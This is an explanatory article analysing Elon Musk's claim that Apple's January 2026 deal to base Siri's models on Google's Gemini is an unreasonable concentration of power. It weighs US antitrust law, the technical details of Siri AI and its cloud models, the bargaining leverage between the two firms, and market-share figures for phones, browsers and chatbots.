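# Elon Musk's criticism of the Apple–Google Gemini deal as a concentration of power

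## What Musk said and what he was answering

On 12 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that an agreement Apple and Google had announced that day "seems like an unreasonable concentration of power for Google" because Google already owns Android and Chrome. *Elon Musk Slams Google, Apple Deal* (Kollmann, 2026) reproduces the one-sentence post in full. Musk was replying to the News from Google account, which had published the companies' joint statement a couple of hours earlier, according to 9to5Mac's *Unsurprisingly, Elon Musk reacts poorly to Apple’s new Google Gemini deal* (2026).

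Android is Google's phone operating system, and Chrome is its web browser. Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and its chatbot app, and the agreement gives Apple the models. Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, then called xAI, makes a competing chatbot, Grok. At the time, the company was suing Apple and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an earlier partnership. Musk has since dropped the case against Apple, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk lässt Wettbewerbsklage gegen Apple fallen* (2026) reported.

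### The announcement

MacStories' *Apple Confirms AI Partnership with Google* recorded that Apple first gave a short comment to the broadcaster CNBC, and that the joint statement followed on X. In the statement, which Google (2026) also put on its own site, the companies announced a "multi-year collaboration" under which Apple will base the next generation of Apple Foundation Models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple Foundation Models power Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features on the iPhone and its other devices. The companies said the new models would help power future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalised version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, due in 2026. *18 January 2026* (Evans, 2026) recalled that Apple had first demonstrated such an assistant in the summer of 2024 and then could not build it.

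Apple said it chose Google because, after "careful evaluation", it had found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models. The companies said Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple controls and uses for requests too demanding for a phone. Evans took this to mean that Google would see no individual user's data. If so, the deal gives Google little chance to gain power in one familiar way, by collecting information from everyone who uses a service. AppleInsider corrected some early reports that Apple was abandoning Siri in favour of Gemini.

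The companies disclosed very little that would help measure Google's gain. They did not give a price or an end date, or say whether Apple may use other suppliers for the same work. It was also unclear how much Google hardware "cloud technology" might involve. When CNBC asked about the terms, Apple declined to comment and Google referred to the joint statement, according to the CNBC report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026). The reported figure of about $1 billion a year from Apple to Google comes from earlier Bloomberg reporting, which Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeated on the day of the announcement. Apple did say that it would make no major changes to its existing arrangement, which lets Siri pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri in major win*.

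### The claims inside the sentence

Musk makes separate claims that call for different evidence. He says that Google gains power from the Gemini deal and that it already has power through Android and Chrome, and he judges the total to be unreasonable.

Whether Google gains power depends on what Musk means by the word, which he did not explain. If he means money, the reported $1 billion a year is small for a company of Google's size. He could also mean reach, since the deal places Google's models behind features on many of Apple's active devices, which RTÉ numbered at more than two billion. Or he could mean dependence. PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out that Apple is building its own models on top of Google's technology, which may make changing suppliers later harder than cancelling an ordinary cloud service. Reach and dependence seem to us the more promising readings, though both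 depend on contract terms that nobody outside the two companies had seen.

Google does own Android and Chrome, as Musk said, but his argument also depends on that ownership and the Apple deal reinforcing each other. Kollmann added this step, arguing that because Google already has Android, a place inside the iPhone would give it a dominance across platforms that no competitor could overcome. The argument has some merit, since Google's technology already runs much of Galaxy AI, the AI features on Samsung's phones, and the deal would make Google a model supplier to both Samsung and Apple. But treating Google's positions on Android and the iPhone as the same kind of control overstates the case, because Google writes Android and can shape what comes with it, whereas on the iPhone Apple designs the assistant and decides what its users see.

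Musk's choice of examples is also a little odd. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising, but Musk mentioned neither business. He named Android and Chrome, which the Department of Justice had wanted the court to consider taking away from Google and which Mehta let it keep in September 2025. Musk may have had that history in mind, but he did not refer to it.

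Musk called the concentration of power "unreasonable" but offered no standard for how much power is too much. A reader could accept that the deal adds to the power Google already had and still find the result tolerable, because Google's models were the best on offer or because rivals have other ways to reach people. Musk did hedge, writing "seems" rather than "is".

He also cited no law, did not explain how the deal would hurt a competitor or a user, and proposed no remedy, such as blocking the deal, opening it to other suppliers, or making Google sell assets. heise online's *AI models* noted that he gave no indication of whether he or his companies might sue. 9to5Mac reported that some readers took the post as a warning of a lawsuit and others as a hint that xAI might make a phone. eWeek's *Elon Musk Slams Apple-Google AI Deal as ‘Unreasonable’ Power Grab* (2026) said he called the deal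 a "dangerous expansion" of Google's influence, which is stronger than anything he wrote.

Musk says he has long had this worry. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (July 2026) summarises an interview with the editor of *The Economist* in which he said he had backed the founding of OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI. This is his own account, given years after the founding and some months after the post, so it is modest evidence about his motives and not evidence about the deal.

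### What a US court would ask

"Concentration of power" is a political phrase, and no US court applies it as a test. The main federal law on dominance by a single company is section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids monopolising a line of trade or attempting to, but does not forbid size alone. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court said a plaintiff in a monopolisation case must prove that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power wilfully, through conduct that shuts rivals out, rather than through a better product, better management or good luck.

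A market, in this sense, is the products that buyers treat as reasonable substitutes for one another within a geographic area. Monopoly power is the ability to control prices in that market or exclude competitors from it. Courts usually infer it from a high market share that newcomers cannot easily erode. In the search case, one of the markets was general search services, where Mehta found that Google handled about 90% of queries, PPC Land reported.

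Musk's sentence does not fit this framework well. A phone operating system, a browser and an AI model are not substitutes for one another, so a court would not simply add up Google's strength in all of them. It would have to define a market, perhaps AI assistants for consumers or AI models that device makers license, and assess Google's strength there. Android and Chrome could still be evidence of how Google reaches users or keeps rivals from reaching them. Kollmann argued that Musk's claims "carry weight" because Google is already a confirmed monopolist. That finding applies to search, and a plaintiff would have to prove separately that Google has a monopoly in AI models.

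Most of the argument about Google has been over the requirement of exclusionary conduct. Fortune reported that Google's lawyer in the search case, John Schmidtlein, told the court that the company had won its place "fair and square". By then the court had already found that Google used anti-competitive deals to lock in its search engine on iPhones and other devices.

An exclusive contract bars or discourages a partner from also carrying a rival's product. A default is the option a device uses unless its owner switches, which the owner is free to do, at least in theory. Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School argued in Bloomberg Law's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) that the practical difference is smaller than it looks. iPhone owners could always use another search engine, but almost none did. Mehta therefore held that a contract can be exclusive in effect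 if it closes off a significant share of the ways to reach users, even if some alternatives remain. Initial reports suggested that the Gemini deal is non-exclusive. Singh responded that the search deals were too, and that iPhone owners may find it harder to change the model underneath Siri than to change a search engine.

The same article gives the best reason to doubt that a section 2 case against the deal would have succeeded when Musk posted. Such a case requires proof of harm to competition, and Singh conceded that the market for AI models looked lively, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all competing. Most people also reached AI tools through separate apps and browsers, not through Siri. Singh called this a catch-22, because by the time a default has done measurable damage, it is hard to reverse. We find this a persuasive criticism of the law, and it means that Musk could be right about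 the danger and still have no legal claim.

Musk's word "unreasonable" has a legal history. Read literally, the Sherman Act outlaws every contract in restraint of trade, but the Supreme Court narrowed this to "unreasonable" restraints, according to teaching slides from NYU Stern. The Gemini deal is a contract, so a court could ask whether it restrains competition unreasonably. Musk, however, applied the word to the amount of power Google ends up with.

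Winning such a case does not guarantee a large remedy, either. Two federal judges have found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither broke up the company (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

### Replies and first reactions

Neither Apple nor Google appears to have answered Musk. In *Elon Musk Reacts to Apple and Google Teaming on Gemini-Powered Siri* (2026), MacRumors said a public response was unlikely but promised to add one if it came. About eleven weeks later, the article still did not include one.

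Much of the early commentary was about Musk himself. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, named him "Jackass of the Week" and sarcastically suggested that Musk would hardly have turned down the same deal for Grok. That is a fair criticism of his motives, but the deal could concentrate power regardless of who complains about it. Wccftech's *Elon Musk Throws A Tantrum As Apple Steals The Icing* engaged more with the substance. It called his complaint misplaced because Google gains a "paltry" $1 billion a year while Apple strengthens its own network. That counters the claim that the deal makes Google much richer, but it doesn't address Google's reach or how much others depend on it.

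Investors and analysts mostly saw the news as good for Google. The Wedbush analyst Dan Ives called it a "major validation moment" (Liedtke, 2026, *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google’*), and the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed $4 trillion for the first time that morning. A rising share price shows that investors expect higher profits, which can come either from a good product or from a hold over competitors.

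In *Elon Musk is right about Apple and Google AI deal*, published in *The Independent*, Moore called Musk's concerns "entirely valid" and said his own stake in AI did not diminish them. Moore added search, digital advertising, web mapping and YouTube to the list of areas where Google is strong, which makes the point about accumulated power more forcefully than Musk had. But Moore, too, did not explain how supplying a model to Apple would strengthen Google in any of them.

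The most useful early analysis, *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus* (Kshirsagar, 2026), appeared three days after the announcement and did not mention Musk. It noted that Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year in search, which Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator now at Princeton, described as in effect a payment not to compete, while Apple pays Google a far smaller sum for an AI service. The low price might mean that advanced models are becoming a commodity that several firms could supply, in which case supplying Apple gives Google little power. Or Apple may have been unable to keep up, and the field is narrowing to a few very large companies. Kshirsagar added that both could be true, with a handful of firms controlling a cheap and interchangeable product, and thought the deal alone could not settle the question.

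## What Google supplies to Apple and what control it gains

When Musk wrote his post, outsiders had little more than a two-paragraph statement to judge how much of Siri would be Google's. Apple gave many of the technical details on 8 June 2026, when it introduced the new version, Siri AI, at its annual developers' conference. Google helped build the models and hosts the most capable one, while Apple runs the assistant and deals with its users. The commercial terms are still secret.

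### The path of a request

In *Apple Is Handing a Lot of Power to Its Huge Rival* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gives the example of an iPhone owner asking Siri to find the three riskiest clauses in a 40-page contract. Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished the column in full.

The request starts on the phone. Apple (2026) said in its press release that Siri AI works through a "system orchestrator". This software uses the Spotlight index, which makes the device's contents searchable, and App Toolbox, apparently the set of actions Siri can take in apps. Both work entirely on the device. If the contract is attached to an old email, the phone should be able to find it without sending the owner's mailbox off the device.

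On its machine learning website, Apple described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and gave the sizes of two of them in parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training.

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | The device | Everyday text tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time) | Apple's more powerful recent devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
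| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Most work that needs a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software |

Olson expected the phone to handle a simple request, such as one for a recipe, but thought the contract would probably go to a Google facility. In that case, AFM 3 Cloud Pro would answer. Apple has matched its models to kinds of task, but it did not give the share of requests each one handles in its June announcements. If Cloud Pro answers one request in a hundred, Google provides a modest hosting service, but if it answers most of the requests that make people want the new Siri, Apple depends on Google's data centres every day.

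The phone encrypts the contract before sending it. According to InfoQ (2026), the data stays encrypted until it reaches a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that its operator should be unable to inspect, and the reply is encrypted on the way back. Apple says the server keeps nothing after it answers. The owner sees the answer under Siri's name, and a new Siri app keeps the conversation and copies it to the owner's other Apple devices through iCloud.

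The companies promised in January that Apple Intelligence would stay on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. That promise still holds, but only because Apple has widened what Private Cloud Compute means. Until June it consisted of Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending it to another company's data centres for the first time. InfoQ called the change "an expansion, not a migration", and Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's.

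### How much of the model is Gemini

Siri AI does not use Google's Gemini assistant, the Android counterpart to Siri, as Lovejoy explained in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (2026). MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, as saying that "the amount of Google Assistant we use is none". His answer is easy to misread because it does not cover how much Apple draws on Google's models.

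Apple AI executive Amar Subramanya said that the company trained the four models for its own chips on proprietary data and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", MacDailyNews reported. In this technique, called distillation, Apple gives a large Gemini model a series of tasks and trains a smaller model on its answers and an account of its reasoning, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026). 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* explained that full access to Gemini also lets Apple train the smaller model to imitate the internal computations that lead to an answer, which can work better than copying the answers alone.

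The smaller model, AFM 3 Core, can answer questions on a phone without contacting Gemini. Google is not involved in producing those answers, although its model helped train AFM 3 Core.

The origin of the fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is less clear. According to Entrepreneur India's *WWDC 2026*, Subramanya described it as equivalent to Google's frontier models, which could mean either that it performs as well as Gemini or that it is a customised Gemini. Apple said that all of its models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised and that it trained them on cloud TPUs, which are Google's AI chips, but it did not say who built the foundation. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* concluded that the cloud models are Apple's and not Gemini. Subramanya's account supports that conclusion for AFM 3 Cloud and the image model, but the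 evidence for Cloud Pro is weaker.

If the companies end their deal, Apple would probably have a stronger claim to keep using a model it trained itself with Gemini's help than an altered copy of Gemini, though the contract could allow or forbid either.

### Release

Apple released iOS 27, the iPhone software that contains the new Siri, on 14 September 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). At first, users had to join a waitlist for the assistant (AppleInsider, *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27*, 2026). Apple had dropped the waitlist by 6 November (Chawake, *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI*, 2026), so as of December 2026 owners of eligible iPhones can download Siri AI immediately.

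Among iPhones, only the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max and models from the iPhone 16 onwards are eligible for Siri AI. Apple said in June that the assistant would launch in beta for devices set to English, and that it would initially be unavailable in China and, on iPhones and iPads, in the European Union. Siri AI is therefore available on far fewer than Apple's two billion active devices.

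### The reported terms

Before the deal was reached, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple was planning to pay that sum for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. It cited unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, who said the two companies were still finalising an agreement. Neither company has confirmed the sum. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told analysts in late January that "we're not releasing the details of that", according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026).

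The $1 billion figure may also be for a different arrangement from the one Apple launched. A November 2025 CNET article, reposted as APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, described the Gemini model as running on Apple's own private cloud servers. Seven months later, Apple's most capable model was running in Google's data centres. If Apple pays separately for that computing, Google could be earning well over $1 billion a year. InfoQ noted in July that the companies had not disclosed the financial terms or how much capacity Apple had committed to use.

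The size of the model is also uncertain. The reported 1.2 trillion parameters would be eight times the 150 billion in the cloud model Apple was using at the time, based on figures in PhoneArena's *Apple will reportedly pay Google $1 billion*. But Apple did not give sizes for its server models in June, so it is unclear whether AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the model Bloomberg's sources meant.

It is still unclear, as it was in January, when the contract ends and whether it is exclusive. CMOtech US noted that Apple and Google also did not say how the contract affects Apple's other AI partnerships or who governs the collaboration.

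Apple's right to adapt the technology is better documented. The Information, citing one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, reported in March 2026 that Apple can adjust how Gemini responds, has "complete access" to the model in its own data centre facilities, and may use that access to produce smaller models. Subramanya's account in June supports the part about smaller models. The right to produce them probably protects Apple more than a low price would, because Apple gets working models of its own. Outsiders do not know whether Apple may keep using those models after the contract ends, or whether it may combine them with a rival's technology.

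### User data

In Google's data centres, Apple has to stop Google from looking inside the machines. Apple said the same rules apply there as on its own servers. Under those rules, the machines keep no data after answering, their operators have no special access while the machines run, and nobody should be able to single out one user's requests.

To enforce this, Apple's devices trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also keeps a permanent, checkable record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak user data, security hardware from at least two independent vendors must verify that component's software, so Google's own security chip alone is not enough. Google Cloud confirmed the main parts of this design, which also uses security features from Intel and Nvidia. Apple promised to publish the software for inspection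 and to let researchers test live machines.

Olson wrote that Apple's executives "offer no explanation for how that works". That seems unfair, since Apple's engineers had published a fairly detailed explanation the day before. But the engineers also said that Google's machines would only gradually reach the full set of protections over the summer, so early users were relying on an unfinished system. According to InfoQ, an updated security guide was due later in 2026.

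If the system works as Apple describes, Google cannot read, keep or train on what people ask Siri. It presumably does learn how much computing Apple uses and when, which would be of some interest to a competitor in phones. A bigger uncertainty is what happens when Siri AI looks up current information online, because Apple did not name the search service in its press release or explain what that service receives. Subject to that uncertainty, access to personal data looks like the weakest part of the case that Google gains power, although Olson thought such data would be Google's "most valuable reward".

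### Answers, branding and product plans

Google has more influence over what Siri says, though only indirectly. A model trained on Gemini's answers is likely to pick up some of Gemini's tendencies and mistakes along with its abilities. Apple then trains the models further. Apple said that it has its own rules for sensitive content, separate guardrail models for different languages, and its own staff to grade answers. It also fully controls the software on the servers, including those in Google's buildings, so Google could not secretly change Siri's answers to questions about Android phones, for example. The contract might restrict how Apple uses the models, as licences for AI models often do, but the companies have not published any such terms.

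Apple also keeps the direct relationship with its customers, who open Siri with the iPhone's side button, see Siri's name, and find their old conversations in Apple's app. The Gemini app gains no users directly from the deal and may lose some, because the new Siri answers questions that iPhone owners might otherwise have taken to Google's app or search engine.

The deal improves Google's reputation. Fortune (2026) recalled that Google's earlier AI products had got facts wrong and recommended glue as a pizza topping, but that by January the company was attracting many cloud customers, partly because of its AI chips. Apple's public statement that Google offered "the most capable foundation" is a strong advertisement to other businesses and may be worth more to Google than the reported fee.

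Google's influence over Apple's product plans is the hardest of these powers to assess. Apple designs the features, and it credits its own researchers with the method behind the most unusual engineering in its June announcement. That engineering lets a phone run AFM 3 Core Advanced, a model too big for its working memory, by storing most of the model in slower flash memory and loading only the parts a request needs. There is no sign that Google can veto features like this.

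Still, Apple's progress now depends partly on Google's. If later Apple models also learn from Gemini, they will improve when Gemini does and may suffer when Google's priorities differ from Apple's. This has apparently caused difficulties already, as The Information's source said that distillation can be tricky because Apple's goals for Siri do not always match Gemini's strengths, according to 9to5Mac. Google's engineers also helped to build the system, so they probably learned something about a competitor's plans. Whether the contract limits how Google may use that knowledge is unknown.

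### Higher prices and the loss of supply

If Google wanted to end the arrangement or charge much more for it, the effect on Apple would depend on the model. The two smaller models are on people's devices, and AFM 3 Cloud and the image model run on Apple's servers. Google has no obvious technical way to switch these models off, though it might have a contractual right to demand that Apple stop using them. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is more exposed because it runs in Google's data centres.

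Apple's own tests give a rough idea of how much the quality of its answers would drop if it lost Cloud Pro. Human graders' overall satisfaction was about 10% higher with Cloud Pro than with AFM 3 Cloud for text, and about 14% higher for questions about images. AFM 3 Cloud was a much bigger improvement over Apple's 2025 server model. In side-by-side comparisons on text, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of prompts and the older model on only 8.7%.

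On these figures, Apple could lose Google's data centres and still have a far better Siri than it had in 2025. But they probably understate how much Siri would lose, because they average over many kinds of request and Apple reserves Cloud Pro for the hardest ones, where the gap may be wider. The figures also come from Apple's own pre-release tests.

The damage would grow with time, because without new Gemini models to learn from, Apple would have to improve its models unaided or find another model to learn from while competitors moved ahead. Google will therefore probably have the most bargaining power when the contract is up for renewal. Nobody outside the companies knows when that will be, what notice Google must give, or whether the contract caps the price. A US court order that limits some of Google's contracts to one year might affect the renewal date if it covers this contract.

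### Does Apple hand leverage to a rival?

Olson argued that the deal gives Google power over Apple. Google already pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on iPhones, and Apple's AI features now need Google's technology too. Once Apple has built its AI around that technology, replacing it would be "expensive and disruptive". Very few companies can build such models, and most of them either are one of the three largest cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) or rent data centres from them. Google could therefore use Apple's dependence to demand better terms for search. Olson wrote that Apple is in some respects becoming a "wrapper", a term for a product that puts its own interface on another company's model.

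The opposing view is that Apple is a strong customer that compared several suppliers. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google, according to PhoneArena. Siegler, a technology writer, cited early reports that Apple's team preferred Anthropic's models, and suggested that the price deterred Apple. Anthropic would have cost $1.5 billion a year, according to reports reposted by APH Networks. If these reports are right, Apple did not choose Google only because its models were "most capable", and at least one other supplier was good enough.

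Apple's bargaining power also has limits. Google could raise a $1 billion annual price by half before Anthropic's reported offer became cheaper, and by more once switching costs were included. But an extra $500 million a year would matter little to a company worth more than $4 trillion. Poor quality and delay are larger risks for Apple, which had already spent two years failing to deliver the Siri it promised in 2024.

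Cook said in January that Apple would continue to develop its own models, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple CEO commits to ‘personal and private’ AI for users*, and PhoneArena reported that Apple planned to rely on Gemini only until those models were powerful enough. These plans are hard to assess. The Information found that Apple's model team had not given up on in-house work, but 9to5Mac thought the team's goals sounded "very unclear". Apple has not said when it expects to do without Google.

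"Wrapper" seems too strong a word for what Apple built. A wrapper sends each question to another company's model and displays the reply, whereas Apple runs four of its five models on its own chips and decides how all five behave. Olson's argument is stronger for the most demanding requests and for future models, where Apple has no proven replacement for Google.

Google could plausibly threaten the search deal to influence Apple, but Apple could also use the deal against Google. Google's search payments to Apple are about twenty times the reported AI fee, which suggests that the iPhone's search traffic is worth far more to Google than the AI contract. If Google put pressure on Apple over AI, Apple could retaliate against Google's search business. Because each company can hurt the other, both have a reason to keep the arrangement going. The arrangement may suit both companies and still harm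 competitors, but it falls some way short of Google controlling Apple.

Much depends on whether advanced models are becoming a commodity, a question Kshirsagar raised in January. If they are, Apple could replace Google fairly cheaply, and Cook could look like a genius for avoiding the enormous sums others spent building them, according to Axios' *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* (2026). If Google instead pulls well ahead of its competitors, Olson's warning will seem much more justified.

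### ChatGPT and the choice of assistant

In January, Apple said it would leave Siri's link to ChatGPT largely alone. But it did not mention ChatGPT when it introduced Siri AI in June, and its description of the new system includes no step that passes a question to OpenAI. These omissions don't prove that Apple removed the option, but they suggest that ChatGPT matters less to Siri than it did, because Apple's new models are meant to answer the general-knowledge questions that Siri used to hand over. Olson wrote that Apple's much deeper relationship with Google had "eclipsed" the one with OpenAI.

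Lloyd (2026), in a personal blog post titled *SIRI IS NOT GOOGLE*, claimed that people can add other companies' models to Siri, writing that Anthropic's Claude "is available as an extension". The post is weak evidence because Apple announced no such extension in its June press release, and the post also states that "Siri Is Now Google", which is wrong on Apple's account of the system.

iPhone owners can still install ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app and use it instead of Siri. But Apple described no setting in June that would let them keep Siri and replace the models underneath it. Apple can change its model supplier, at some cost, while people who use Siri have to accept whichever supplier Apple chooses.

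## How much of the route to AI users Google and a few other firms control

The one reason Musk gave for objecting to the Gemini deal was that Google also has Android and Chrome. Both products are enormous, and Google puts its AI into them. Yet ChatGPT's website gets more than twice the traffic of the Gemini chatbot's, even though OpenAI owns no phone operating system and no browser of comparable size. Google leads in phone operating systems and browsers but comes second in chatbot visits, so assessing Musk's objection requires looking at both and at how much the first affects the second.

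### Phones and browsers

Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly every smartphone outside China. MobiLoud's *Android vs iOS Market Share* (2026) reports StatCounter's measurements of mobile web traffic for January to September 2026. Android accounted for 68.5% of this traffic worldwide and iOS, the iPhone's operating system, for 31.3%. In the United States, iOS led Android by 59.8% to 40.1%. The split was close to even in Britain, while Android had 93.7% in India.

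Android's share is slightly higher in sales figures, which leave out older phones still in use. In the third quarter of 2026, Android phones made up 74% of sales worldwide, iPhones 21%, and phones running HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). In the US, iPhones made up 54% and Android phones 46%.

Android is losing share worldwide on both measures. Its share of sales was 79% a year earlier. The Gemini deal therefore gave Google a role on iPhones, which were gaining share. iPhones also matter more to a company that sells subscriptions, because iOS brought in 73% of the $79.5 billion that people spent on app subscriptions in 2025, according to MobiLoud.

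Google has less control over Android phones than Apple has over the iPhone. Google's own Pixel phones account for only 2.0% of the world's mobile web traffic. Samsung, Xiaomi and hundreds of smaller brands make the other Android phones and have some say over which apps and assistants come with them. In China, where Android accounted for 60% of third-quarter sales, phones generally come without Google's apps.

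TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Chrome carried 68.6% of human web traffic worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8% for Apple's Safari and 6.9% for Microsoft's Edge. The report uses data from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and filters out bots. In the US, Chrome's share was 56.6% in June. Worldwide figures by device from the middle of 2026 show that being the default browser matters on some devices but not on others.

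| Device | Default browser | Chrome's share | Main rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phones and tablets | Usually Chrome | 93.2% | Samsung Internet, 4.7% |
| iPhones | Safari | 25.1% | Safari, 74.4% |
| Macs | Safari | 57.9% | Safari, 35.5% |
| Windows computers | Edge | 68.9% | Edge, 19.5% |

On computers, people have replaced the default browser in very large numbers. On phones they mostly have not.

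### Where Google puts Gemini

Google builds the Gemini app into Android, so Android owners don't have to look for it. According to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), the app on Android can automate actions such as booking a ride or reserving a table in more than 40 popular apps.

Google offers Gemini inside its Chrome browser, so people can use it without going to a separate website. It was bringing this feature to Android phones in August 2026, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). That month it also announced the Pixel 11 phones, which have hardware designed for Gemini.

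Samsung is the biggest Android brand, with about a fifth of mobile web traffic both worldwide and in the US. Its phones offer the Gemini app by default, according to Joux (2026), *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, an article in a French media review. Samsung made that choice, so the placement depends on a contract or on Samsung's preference, and Google could lose it. Google has also added Gemini features to its search engine and its Workspace office software, where it controls the placement itself.

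Some evidence suggests that placement on Android brings in users. Google reported more than 100 million active users of the Gemini app on iOS, out of more than a billion in total. That is about a tenth, although iPhones account for nearly a third of mobile web traffic. The comparison is rough, since many of the billion may use Gemini on a computer and Google did not say whether the iOS figure is monthly. But iPhone owners, who have to download the app, seem less likely to use it.

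### How many people use each assistant

Firms that estimate chatbot use count different things. Similarweb estimates website visits. Its October figures appear in a Taiwanese news report, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), and its figures for 16 January, four days after Musk's post, appear in PPC Land (2026). The Taiwanese report also gives shares of the assistant-app market from the research firm Sensor Tower. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) covers how many Americans open each app on a given day. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by Graphite that combines website and app sessions for six chatbots. In the table, "Gemini" means the chatbot.

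| What the firm counted | Place and date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok | Meta AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | World, 16 January 2026 | 64.6% | 22% | – | 3.5% | – | PPC Land |
| Website visits | World, October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% | – | – | 林 |
| Assistant apps | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | – | – | 林 |
| Daily app users | US, September 2026 | Largest | 17.2% | – | – | 17.7% | Apptopia |
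| Website and app sessions | September 2026 | Over 81% | – | – | – | – | EconoTimes |

ChatGPT comes first in every row, but its lead varies widely. The 81% is probably so high partly because ChatGPT's users come back more often, which raises a count of sessions much more than a count of people. In November 2025, ChatGPT users spent about 17 minutes a day in the app and Gemini users about 11, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

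The figures for the smaller assistants are less reliable. Sensor Tower estimated that each company outside the top three had less than 5% in May, yet Apptopia ranked Meta's assistant ahead of Gemini in the US by September. Estimates of Grok's share differ even more. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Grok had 15.2% in Apptopia's app data around the time of Musk's post, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Similarweb put the share of Grok's website at 3.5%. In October, all websites outside the top three together had 8.6% of visits, so Grok's share of visits cannot have been higher than that.

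Google and OpenAI look closer by their own user counts. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 650 million the previous October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A billion weekly users is harder to reach, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

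All these figures probably understate Google's reach. Similarweb leaves out apps, including the Gemini app on Android. Google's figure of a billion excludes the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs, as well as AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search, which has more than a billion monthly users of its own. A question to Siri does not count as a visit to Gemini, even if a model that Google helped to build answers it, so the Gemini deal could become very large without changing any number in the table.

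The trend in website visits doesn't suggest that Google is coming to dominate the market. Gemini's share rose from 13.6% in October 2025 to about 27.8% in May, then fell to 24.2%. Chrome's share of web traffic hardly changed in that time. If people's choice of browser decided their choice of chatbot, Gemini would have far more than a quarter of visits, and its share would not have fallen over the summer.

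### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 (100²) when one company has the whole market, and 100 when a hundred companies have 1% each. Squaring gives large companies more weight. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US competition agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, and presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to such a market's index.

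Suppose that iPhones are 60% of phones and Android phones 40%, which is close to the US split, and that the market consists only of the assistants built into them. If Apple supplies the models behind its own assistant and Google supplies those behind Android's, the index is 60² + 40² = 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. Suppose Google then becomes the model supplier for both. The index rises to 10,000 if shares are assigned by model supplier, because Google has 100%. It stays at 5,200 if shares are assigned by who controls the assistant, because Apple still designs Siri and can replace Google.

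The first result measures how many phones would be worse off if Google's models declined in quality or became more expensive, while the second counts the companies that decide what a built-in assistant does. Musk's sentence sounds like a claim about the first, but his word "power" fits the second better.

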